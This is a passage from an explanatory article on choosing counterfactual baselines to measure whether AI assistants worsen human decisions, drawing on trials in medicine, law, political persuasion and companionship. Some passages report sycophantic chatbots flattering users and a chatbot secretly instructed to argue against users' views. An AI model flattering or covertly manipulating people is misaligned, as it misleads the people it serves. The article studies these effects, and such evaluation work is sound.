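# How to tell whether an AI assistant made human decisions worse: choosing and measuring the counterfactual baseline

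## What it means for an assistant to have made a decision worse

An AI assistant gives advice on a decision that a person still makes. Radiologists use assistants to find fractures on X-rays, lawyers to search case law, judges to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and programmers to write and check code. Some decisions made with an assistant turn out badly, as some did before assistants existed. The assistant made a decision worse only if the person would have decided better without it. Judging an assistant therefore means working out what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

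*A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* describes a real case in which an elderly patient fell and hurt the left shoulder. An AI program identified a fracture of the upper arm bone on the X-rays, with the pieces still in place. The radiologist confirmed the fracture but did not report that the shoulder was also dislocated. An emergency physician with little experience of reading X-rays trusted the report, and an orthopedic surgeon, told only of the fracture, recommended a follow-up in two weeks. New X-rays then showed the dislocation, and a second look at the first set showed that it had been there from the start. The patient was left with a complete rotator cuff tear and severely restricted shoulder movement.

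The facts of the case don't show whether the program caused the radiologist to miss the dislocation. The radiologist may have stopped searching once the program had pointed out a fracture. That would be automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or the lack of any, instead of checking for oneself. But radiologists also miss dislocations when they work alone, and this one might have missed it without the program.

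### Why counting bad cases does not settle it

Collecting more cases like this does not help much. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, sold a navigation system called TruDi that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, after the device had been on the market for about three years, the company added machine learning to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunction or injury by then and has received at least 100 since, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. Two patients sued after strokes, and one alleges that the product "was arguably safer before" the change.

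That allegation is a claim about a baseline, and the reports are not enough to test it. Converting the counts of 8 and 100 into rates would require the number of operations in each period, and hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The company has an interest in saying so, but the FDA also cautions that such reports alone cannot establish blame. Similar data are missing across medical AI. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence, 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm, but no reliable estimate exists of how often such harm occurs.

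The share of an assistant's responses that were judged harmful and adopted doesn't show how many decisions the assistant made worse. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators examined nearly 1,500 responses that a language model gave to clinicians in African primary care and judged 115 (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of those cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. In the 67 cases of full or partial adoption, some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without the assistant, or a more dangerous one. The count of 67 also leaves out any bad plans that the other responses prevented.

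### Potential outcomes

Each of these counts lacks a *counterfactual baseline*, meaning the decisions, or the rate of bad decisions, that would have occurred without the assistant or with a stated alternative, such as an older program. The simplest baseline is the *unaided decision*, which a person makes, or would have made, without the assistant.

Statisticians describe baselines in terms of *potential outcomes*. A potential outcome is what would happen in a given case under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurred. The patient with the injured shoulder had two potential outcomes, one with the program in use, which occurred, and one with the radiologist working alone, which did not. Nobody can observe both, and statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, starts from this problem and asks how many people a change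 can hurt without anyone being able to tell.

Y(1) is the outcome of a case with the assistant and Y(0) is its outcome without the assistant, where 1 means a serious error and 0 means none. Each case therefore belongs to one of four groups. Suppose people make 10,000 decisions with an assistant and commit 300 serious errors, and the same people would have committed 320 on the same cases without it. The table shows two ways to divide the cases among the four groups that give these totals.

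| Group | Y(0), unaided | Y(1), with the assistant | Cases, version A | Cases, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong either way | 1 | 1 | 240 | 300 |
| Rescued by the assistant | 1 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmed by the assistant | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Right either way | 0 | 0 | 9,620 | 9,680 |

The *net effect* is the rate of bad decisions with the assistant minus the rate under the baseline. In both versions it is 3.0% minus 3.2%, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. *Attributable harm* is the bad outcomes that occurred with the assistant and would not have occurred under the baseline. In version A there are 60 of these. The assistant also prevented 80 bad outcomes that would have occurred under the baseline, so there were 20 fewer overall even though it made 60 decisions worse. An investigator who attributed all 300 errors to the assistant would overstate its harm fivefold.

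In version B the assistant harmed nobody. An evaluator who knows only the two totals cannot tell the versions apart, and the number harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 300. Kallus gives an example from online platforms, where companies test two versions of a page on different users. If half the users shown each version click, the change may have affected no one, or it may have won over one half of the users and put off the other half. He proves that even unlimited data from a perfect experiment cannot determine the number harmed, except in degenerate cases, such as when everybody would have had the same outcome under one of the conditions. This is because, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, the number depends on how the two potential outcomes pair up within each individual, while the data show only how common each outcome is by itself.

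Researchers can come closer to identifying the four groups by having the same person decide twice, first alone and then with advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images this way. After seeing the program's diagnosis, they corrected 384 initial errors (apparent rescues) and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones (apparent harms). But in 33 of those 46, the program had given the same correct answer as the clinician, who then switched to a different one, so bad advice can explain at most the other 13. The evidence for the rescues is stronger, because in 379 of the 384 the clinician switched to the program's answer. However, people who expect advice may try less hard the first time, which would make their first answer worse than a true unaided decision and make the program look more useful than it is.

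### Counterfactual misses

People judging an assistant seldom treat its rescues and harms as cancelling out, even when equal numbers of each make the net effect zero. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call the poor decisions attributable to using AI *counterfactual misses* and the good ones *counterfactual hits*. Their opening example is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers, a figure that deserves some caution because it is the company's own. About a week later a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's license, and General Motors took the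 taxis off the road everywhere. The dragging was a counterfactual miss, because a human driver would not have done it, and Lehner and Yeo's point is that the overall accident rate seems to have played little part in the decision by comparison.

They illustrate the mechanism with a hypothetical cancer screening example. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the assistant, clinicians find 25 cancers that they would have missed alone, and miss 10 that they would have found. The assistant also prevents 90 false alarms and causes 70 new ones. Overall, patients are better off on both counts, because clinicians detect 80% of the cancers instead of 72.5% and correctly clear 80% of the healthy patients instead of 77.5%.

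A missed cancer leads to a review of the patient's care, while a correct diagnosis gives nobody a reason to review it. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80% of the misses and 1% of the rescues to the assistant. On those figures, reviewers would find 8 of the 10 cancers missed because of the assistant and, on average, 0.25 of the 25 rescues. Their files would contain 32 misses for every rescue, although there were actually five rescues for every two misses.

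Blame adds to the imbalance because a clinician has a professional duty to make the final judgment, and one who missed a cancer that she would have caught alone appears to have handed that duty to a machine. Lehner and Yeo therefore set the penalty for a discovered miss at 30 and the benefit of a discovered rescue at 5, on a scale where correctly clearing a healthy patient is worth 1. Better diagnoses raise the clinic's value per patient from 0.18 to 0.40, but the penalty for discovered misses lowers it to 0.15, so the clinic does better with the assistant switched off. If the penalty were 15, the value would be 0.27 and the clinic should keep the assistant.

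Hindsight adds further bias, because experts who look back at an error tend to feel sure they would not have made it. They then count some cases that would have been wrong with or without the assistant as counterfactual misses.

Some evidence suggests that blame does not always fall where Lehner and Yeo expect. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. When the radiologist had dismissed a problem that the AI flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong. Yet in those cases the AI may have contributed to the error, because the radiologist may have deferred to it, whereas it did nothing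 to cause the error when the radiologist overruled its correct warning. Jurors might decide differently if a review had established what the radiologist would have seen alone. As things stand, complaints, lawsuits and verdicts are a poor guide to which errors an assistant caused.

### Randomized trials and their vocabulary

A fairer comparison has to be set up before anyone knows how the cases turn out. In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly choose which people or cases get the assistant. The rest form the *control group*, and their results are the baseline.

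Random assignment addresses *confounding*, which arises when a third factor influences both the use of the assistant and the quality of the decision. If doctors consult an assistant mainly about difficult patients, assisted decisions will contain more errors than unassisted ones even when the advice is excellent. Random assignment spreads the difficult patients about evenly across the two groups, apart from chance imbalances, and does the same for differences that nobody recorded.

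*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, illustrates how counting errors without a control group can overstate the harm an assistant caused. Doctors in one condition saw an assistant's diagnostic suggestions during the consultation. In the other condition, the assistant ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden. The assistant was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of the 120 other consultations, and in 19 of those 47 (40%) the doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis without having seen it. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened anyway, which leaves about eight attributable to the assistant.

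Eight is an estimate from a small sample, and another set of consultations would have given a different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. In this study, the odds of matching the wrong suggestion (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 2.08 times as high when doctors could see it, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 5.19. Since the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, showing the wrong advice may have done no harm, but the data are also compatible with a fivefold increase in the odds. The comparison also covers only the consultations in which the assistant was wrong, and an estimate of the net effect would have to include those in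 which it was right.

An evaluator first states the alternative to the assistant, then defines a bad decision and finds a way to detect one that works equally well with and without the assistant. The evaluator then compares decisions made with the assistant to those made under the alternative, using random assignment where possible and otherwise a substitute such as a staged rollout. The evaluator uses the results to estimate the net effect, with its confidence interval, and examines how the errors arose, including any loss of skill among users. It is sensible to ask how likely it is that the assistant caused a particular harm only after these steps.

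## Choosing what the assistant is compared with

People without an AI assistant may search the web, ask a colleague, open a reference book or decide without help. An evaluator has to state which of these people would do instead of using the assistant, because the assistant can reduce errors compared with one alternative and increase them compared with another.

In the earlier invented example, 10,000 assisted decisions included 300 serious errors. Suppose that on the same cases the workers would have made 400 serious errors with no help, 330 after a web search and 250 after asking an experienced colleague. Without the assistant, half of them would have searched, 30% would have asked a colleague and 20% would have worked without help. If the three groups' cases are equally hard, that mixture gives 165 + 75 + 80 = 320 errors, the baseline in that example.

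| Compared with | Question the comparison answers | Errors under the baseline | Net effect per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help at all | Does the advice do anything for people? | 400 | −100 |
| Web search | Is the assistant better than the tool it replaces? | 330 | −30 |
| An experienced colleague | Is it better than advice from a person? | 250 | +50 |
| Usual practice | What changes when people get the assistant? | 320 | −20 |
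| An earlier version | Is the update an improvement? | 310 | −10 |
| The AI deciding alone | Does the person's involvement help? | 280 | +20 |
| An ideal decision-maker | How many errors remain? | 0 | +300 |

The assistant performs equally well in every row. If *r* is the error rate with the assistant, and *a* and *b* are the rates under two baselines, the net effects are *r* − *a* and *r* − *b*. They differ by *b* − *a*, which depends only on the baselines. Whenever *r* lies between *a* and *b*, the assistant increases errors relative to one baseline and reduces them relative to the other.

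The result also depends on who adopts the assistant. If only the workers who would have asked a colleague switch to it, their error rate rises from 2.5% to 3%, even though the assistant beats usual practice across the whole workforce.

### Who needs which baseline

Comparing the assistant with no help is useful early in development, when a maker wants to know whether the advice affects people. But people rarely face a real choice between the two, and the comparison becomes hard to run once everyone in an occupation uses an assistant. A group that gets no help can also make it easier to interpret a comparison between two kinds of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person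 and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. Without the third group, the researchers could not have told whether both kinds of advice had the same effect or neither had any.

A maker deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the version it would replace. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with a similar design. Some of the 3,160 participants used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income. After eight weeks, the covert version had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one, which is very small compared with the usual spread of opinion. This comparison measures the effect of the instructions but not any influence the two versions share, so a maker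 who tests only against its last release cannot learn whether either version is better than no assistant.

An employer should compare the assistant with the tools that staff would otherwise use, including any that the same money could buy. A hospital that already pays for a medical reference service learns little from a trial whose control group had no reference tools.

A regulator deciding whether to allow or withdraw an assistant needs to compare it with usual practice, averaged over the people who would use it. A court needs to know what the particular doctor would have done for the particular patient without the assistant, using the other tools available in the clinic. The court may also ask whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would, but the answer does not establish what would have happened without the assistant.

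### The AI alone, and people using it

Bean and colleagues (2026) measured performance against two of these baselines in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in Nature Medicine. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they liked.

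Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better on either measure than the control group, which represented usual practice. They did some 60 percentage points worse than the models alone at identifying conditions.

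The second comparison is the relevant one for a member of the public. The models tested alone received the complete written scenario, but in conversation they had only what the participants told them. Someone who falls ill at home has no such write-up, so they can't choose a model with a 94.9% success rate. The AI-alone figure is still useful to a developer because it shows that the problem lies more in the exchange between person and model than in the model's medical knowledge.

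The AI-alone baseline matters most to an organization that might let the AI decide without a person. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy. In one study they cite, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it. This comparison leaves out how physicians scored without GPT-4, so it can't show whether GPT-4 made them worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The models have also since been superseded, so the AI-alone scores may understate what current systems can do. In bail decisions, the AI-alone baseline is harder to measure because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved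 if released.

### Error-free and usual-practice standards

An ideal decision-maker makes no errors, so the net effect against that baseline cannot be below zero, and any assistant whose users still make mistakes fails. In the invented example, users make 300 errors with the assistant, which is 300 more than an ideal decision-maker would make but 20 fewer than under the usual practice before it.

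Fixed standards can also be too lenient. Suppose a team makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 decisions without an assistant and 100 with it. The assisted team avoids serious errors in 99% of its decisions and would pass a rule that requires 98%, although the assistant has doubled the team's serious errors.

Financial advice from real AI products shows how the comparisons can disagree. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane found that AI recommends too little gradual drawdown of savings in retirement, struggles to adjust spending after an income shock and lets portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. An adviser who followed standard economic models would do better. Yet he also found that following the AI would bring people closer to those models' recommendations than they are now. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations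 in which most users over 30 built up meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. Simulated users follow advice more faithfully than real ones do, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Even so, the comparison with what people do now is a reason to keep the product available while its maker works on the faults.

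### Tappin's argument about chatbots

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin, a persuasion researcher at the London School of Economics, argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. Drug researchers usually test a new treatment against the existing standard of care for the same reason, since a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what patients already take. Tappin accepts that different comparisons serve different purposes, but argues that anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and society should compare them with whatever people would have been doing instead.

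Tappin begins with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other model. Tappin points out that in one experiment the non-sycophantic model was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some of the difference may therefore come from a critical model making people more contrite. A third group who talked to a friend, or to nobody, would have helped separate the two effects.

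Cheng and colleagues also found that models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, but the humans were Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who may be less indulgent than friends and spouses. For one set of posts, the researchers chose only cases in which Reddit users had already condemned the poster, so the human approval rate was zero. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of those cases, which is worrying but doesn't measure how much more they flatter people than a friend would.

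#### Mental health and loneliness

Dartmouth researchers built a therapy chatbot called Therabot and randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it or to join a waiting list. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports larger improvements among the users after four and eight weeks. Tappin notes that people on a waiting list may get worse because they know they are missing treatment, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

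Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms and quotes a researcher who called the results comparable to the best outpatient therapy. That reduction is measured from users' own symptoms at the start, and some users would have improved anyway. The trial had no comparison group in therapy with a person, so the comparison with outpatient therapy relies on other studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

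*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) covers more alternatives. In one experiment, each participant spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with the stranger and 3.1 with YouTube, and rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. This puts the chatbot 11.7 points ahead of doing nothing, 3.7 ahead of YouTube and 0.3 or 0.4 behind the stranger. These figures are rough because the groups were small and began at different levels, and because the researchers excluded about half their recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question. Including those people did not change the direction of the results.

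In a second experiment, participants talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a short daily survey. On average, loneliness after the chat was about 5.5 points lower than in the control group, and it was significantly lower on four of the seven days. Neither experiment compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family, the alternative that critics of AI companions mainly have in mind.

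The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used a different control condition in its trial of personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies or interests with the same model. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who sought personal advice reported following it, while 59.5% of the control group reported following whatever advice came up in their conversations. Well-being did not differ between the groups at that point.

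This design separates the effect of advice about personal problems from the general effect of a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. It cannot show whether people would have been better off talking to a friend or keeping the problem to themselves, because everyone talked to an AI. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful messages, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen, so the trial tested a version of GPT-4o with more safeguards than the ordinary one.

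#### Political knowledge

Experiments on political knowledge give a fairly consistent ranking. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to research crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no assistance. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no assistance, but not substantively more than people using Google.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The main trial randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or, as the control condition, an internet search engine. The two topics each person did not research served as a second comparison. Research increased belief in true statements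 relative to false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model. The extra effect of using a chatbot instead of a search engine was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had defined effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, so the interval doesn't rule out a difference they would consider meaningful. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

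A follow-up with 1,711 people changed the control to GPT-4o with its standard instructions, and compared it with GPT-4o instructed to persuade or to flatter. Beliefs again changed by about the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that chatbots left people better informed. That is true compared with doing no research, but chatbots and search engines nearly tied. Search engines now often display AI summaries, so a new trial with a search engine as the control would compare one use of AI with another.

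Expert-written material is a more demanding comparison. Tappin cites a 2026 review in which chatbots sometimes left people with less accurate scientific beliefs than text from expert bodies did. But in *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a traditional digital guide to the 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot with access to the official guide. The chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions. A chatbot that draws on the experts' text may avoid this disadvantage, at least for factual questions about a ballot.

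#### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK in which AI models argued for political positions. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. These figures imply that the message moved opinions about 7 points and the conversation about 10, compared with no persuasion. A campaign that would otherwise have sent the message therefore gains about 3 points by using the chatbot, and one that would have sent nothing gains about 10.

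Video advertisements are a more realistic alternative for a campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Compared with an unrelated video, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5, a difference of 6.8 points. Earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the result has changed as models have improved.

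Tappin wrote that reliable comparisons with trained human persuaders were still missing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive. The result applies to typed conversation, and a canvasser at the door has other advantages, such as being harder to ignore.

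Experiments also pay participants for their attention, which campaigns cannot do with voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that $199.74 of Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot produced 55 conversations. Assuming that each conversation was as persuasive as those in its survey experiments, the paper estimates a cost per vote of $74, compared with $100 for conventional advertising on the higher of its two cost estimates. That assumption is generous, since people who click on such an advertisement may differ from paid participants.

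#### The missing baseline in the law

The same problem affects regulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found no statement in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" means. It might mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with the other information and people the user could have turned to. The meaning a court adopts could determine whether a company faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

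To find out what chatbots replace, researchers need to observe what people do without them. Tappin suggests methods from studies of social media, including time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up the product for a while. He warns that the answer will change as more people use chatbots. For example, a friend whom someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

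### When usual practice is poor

Usual practice can seem too low a standard where care or legal help is bad or hard to get. A mediocre assistant may be better than a long wait for a therapist or a tenant's own guess at the law, but critics can reasonably worry that approving it on those grounds would make second-rate help permanent for people who cannot afford better.

The reply is that removing the assistant returns people to the practice that the critics consider inadequate. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Many of those patients would still have no therapist if a chatbot were banned. A regulator who rejects an assistant because it falls short of excellent care, when its users would otherwise get worse care or none, leaves them worse off.

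The reply is convincing when the only choice is between keeping the assistant and removing it. If a health service could spend the same money on nurses, the comparison should also include care from those nurses. A regulator can also require the maker to fix a known fault as a condition of keeping the assistant on the market, in which case the assistant should be compared with the repaired version.

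Evaluators also need to test the assistant in the form people will get. During the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot's inappropriate responses 13 times. The trial therefore compared a professionally supervised chatbot with a waiting list. People who cannot find a therapist may well be offered the chatbot without supervision, and the trial did not test whether that is better than waiting.

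## Choosing how to measure a worse decision

Suppose a food company asks its lawyer whether to put a warning label on a product that contains an allergen. The lawyer writes a memo advising against the label, and the company follows the advice. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI assistant made this decision worse could judge the memo and its reasoning, the decision (whether the advice was right), or the outcome (whether a customer falls ill and sues).

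Grading documents is quick and can expose weak reasoning even when the conclusion happens to be correct. But AI assistants are good at producing clear, well-organized text, and a memo can have both qualities and still recommend the wrong thing.

When there is a right answer, judging the decision avoids that problem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial on debt collection cases in which the plaintiff won because the defendant never responded. People using a purpose-built AI tool reviewed these cases faster and more accurately. But many legal decisions have no single right answer, and competent lawyers could disagree about the warning label. Judging only the decision also gives a lawyer who guesses correctly the same score as one who reasons correctly.

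Outcomes matter most to the client, but they arrive late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose good advice leads to a lawsuit 1% of the time and bad advice 3% of the time. If an assistant raises the share of bad advice from 10% to 15%, lawsuits rise only from 12 to 13 per 1,000 clients. An evaluator who counted lawsuits would need an enormous trial to detect this 50% increase in bad advice. In some fields, such as bail, the decision also determines whether anyone can observe the outcome.

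Measures of documents, decisions and outcomes can give different results. In a trial in Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant wrote better notes, but their patients' outcomes did not change. The better notes may not have mattered to patients, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. It is usually best to judge the decision itself where experts can agree on what was right, and to use documents and outcomes as checks.

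### Blind grading

Graders who know which work involved AI may mark it down because they distrust AI, or up because they expect it to be good. Blind grading avoids both biases by hiding which work involved AI. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used blind grading in the first randomized trial of a language model's effect on human legal analysis. The trial took place in the summer of 2023 and used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

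Fifty-nine law students at the University of Minnesota completed four tasks: a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo about an allergen warning. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. One used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo, so every task had both assisted and unaided work.

| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | 95% interval | Change in time |
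|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −0.03 to 0.37 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | 0.07 to 0.41 | −32.1% |
| Employee handbook | +0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −0.34 to 0.18 | −11.8% |

Students with GPT-4 worked faster on every task, but only their contracts clearly improved. The interval for the memo includes a drop of a third of a grade point, about the difference between a B+ and a B. The researchers told students to imagine a client who was sensitive to fees, and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Students with GPT-4 may therefore have used it to finish sooner instead of writing something better.

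Blinding can fail if the text reveals that the writer used an assistant. In a later trial, researchers noticed that AI-assisted work was largely free of typos and comma splices, which a grader could use as a clue. An evaluator can check for this by asking graders to guess which documents were assisted and seeing whether they do better than chance.

#### Agreement between graders

In the GPT-4 trial, one grader marked all the work on a given task. A strict grader is strict with both groups, so the strictness largely cancels out when the groups are compared. But with only one set of grades, readers cannot tell whether another expert would have reached the same result.

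Researchers with two graders often report *kappa*, which measures how much the graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of memos and agree on 90% of all memos. Two graders who passed 90% of memos at random would still agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, here (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

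*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.97 for two reviewers who checked programs against a fixed list of security mistakes. Graders who assess the quality of a legal argument will probably agree less, because they have more to interpret. Even high agreement does not prove that the grades are right, since two graders with the same training can overlook the same error.

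#### Grading by language models

Language models can grade thousands of documents cheaply, but Egli and Balebako (2026) warn in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that the models can introduce hallucinations and other errors. Human review is slow and needs checks for consistency, and programs that scan code for known faults have biases. Egli and Balebako prefer the scanning programs because their results are repeatable, although a program can make the same mistake every time it runs.

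Grading mistakes distort a comparison most when they affect one group more than the other. Suppose the set of assisted documents and the set of unaided documents each contain 100 serious errors. If a grader catches 80 of the errors in the unaided work but only 60 in the assisted work, perhaps because the assisted text sounds more confident, the assistant will appear to have reduced errors by a quarter. Human graders can make this mistake too. Before relying on a language model to grade, an evaluator should have experts regrade a random sample from each group and check that the model misses errors at about the same rate in both.

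### When quality and invented sources both increase

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer tools with no AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that 127 law students each completed six tasks: two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. Clio, which now offers Vincent, puts the number of students at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

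Quality improved on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which describes the working paper, reports gains of about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract students had to draft. The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks.

The researchers also counted hallucinations, which in legal work include citations to cases that do not exist. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes the working paper's totals of 11 in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 with no AI. The work done with o1-preview thus had 7 more hallucinations than the unaided work, and the work done with Vincent had 1 fewer.

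These are small numbers. If o1-preview had no effect and the 15 errors across its group and the unaided group were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. vLex's headline that Vincent hallucinated "even fewer than humans" relies on a difference of one error. It is safer to say that Vincent users made about as many of these errors as students working alone, and that o1-preview users may well have made more.

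Quality and hallucinations could rise together because of how the researchers defined quality. AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's public registration, lists five criteria: accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Law professors scored each from 1 to 7, and the overall score was the average. Consider two invented memos:

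| Criterion | Unaided memo | Assisted memo that cites an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Analysis | 4 | 5 |
| Organization | 4 | 6 |
| Clarity | 4 | 6 |
| Professionalism | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The assisted memo scores 24% higher, but a lawyer who filed it could be fined. In the real trial, both tools improved clarity, organization and professionalism, though the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

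The productivity figures are even less informative about bad decisions, because the researchers defined productivity as quality divided by minutes. A memo that scores 4 after one hour therefore has a higher productivity (0.067) than one that scores 6 after two hours (0.05).

### Weighting errors by severity

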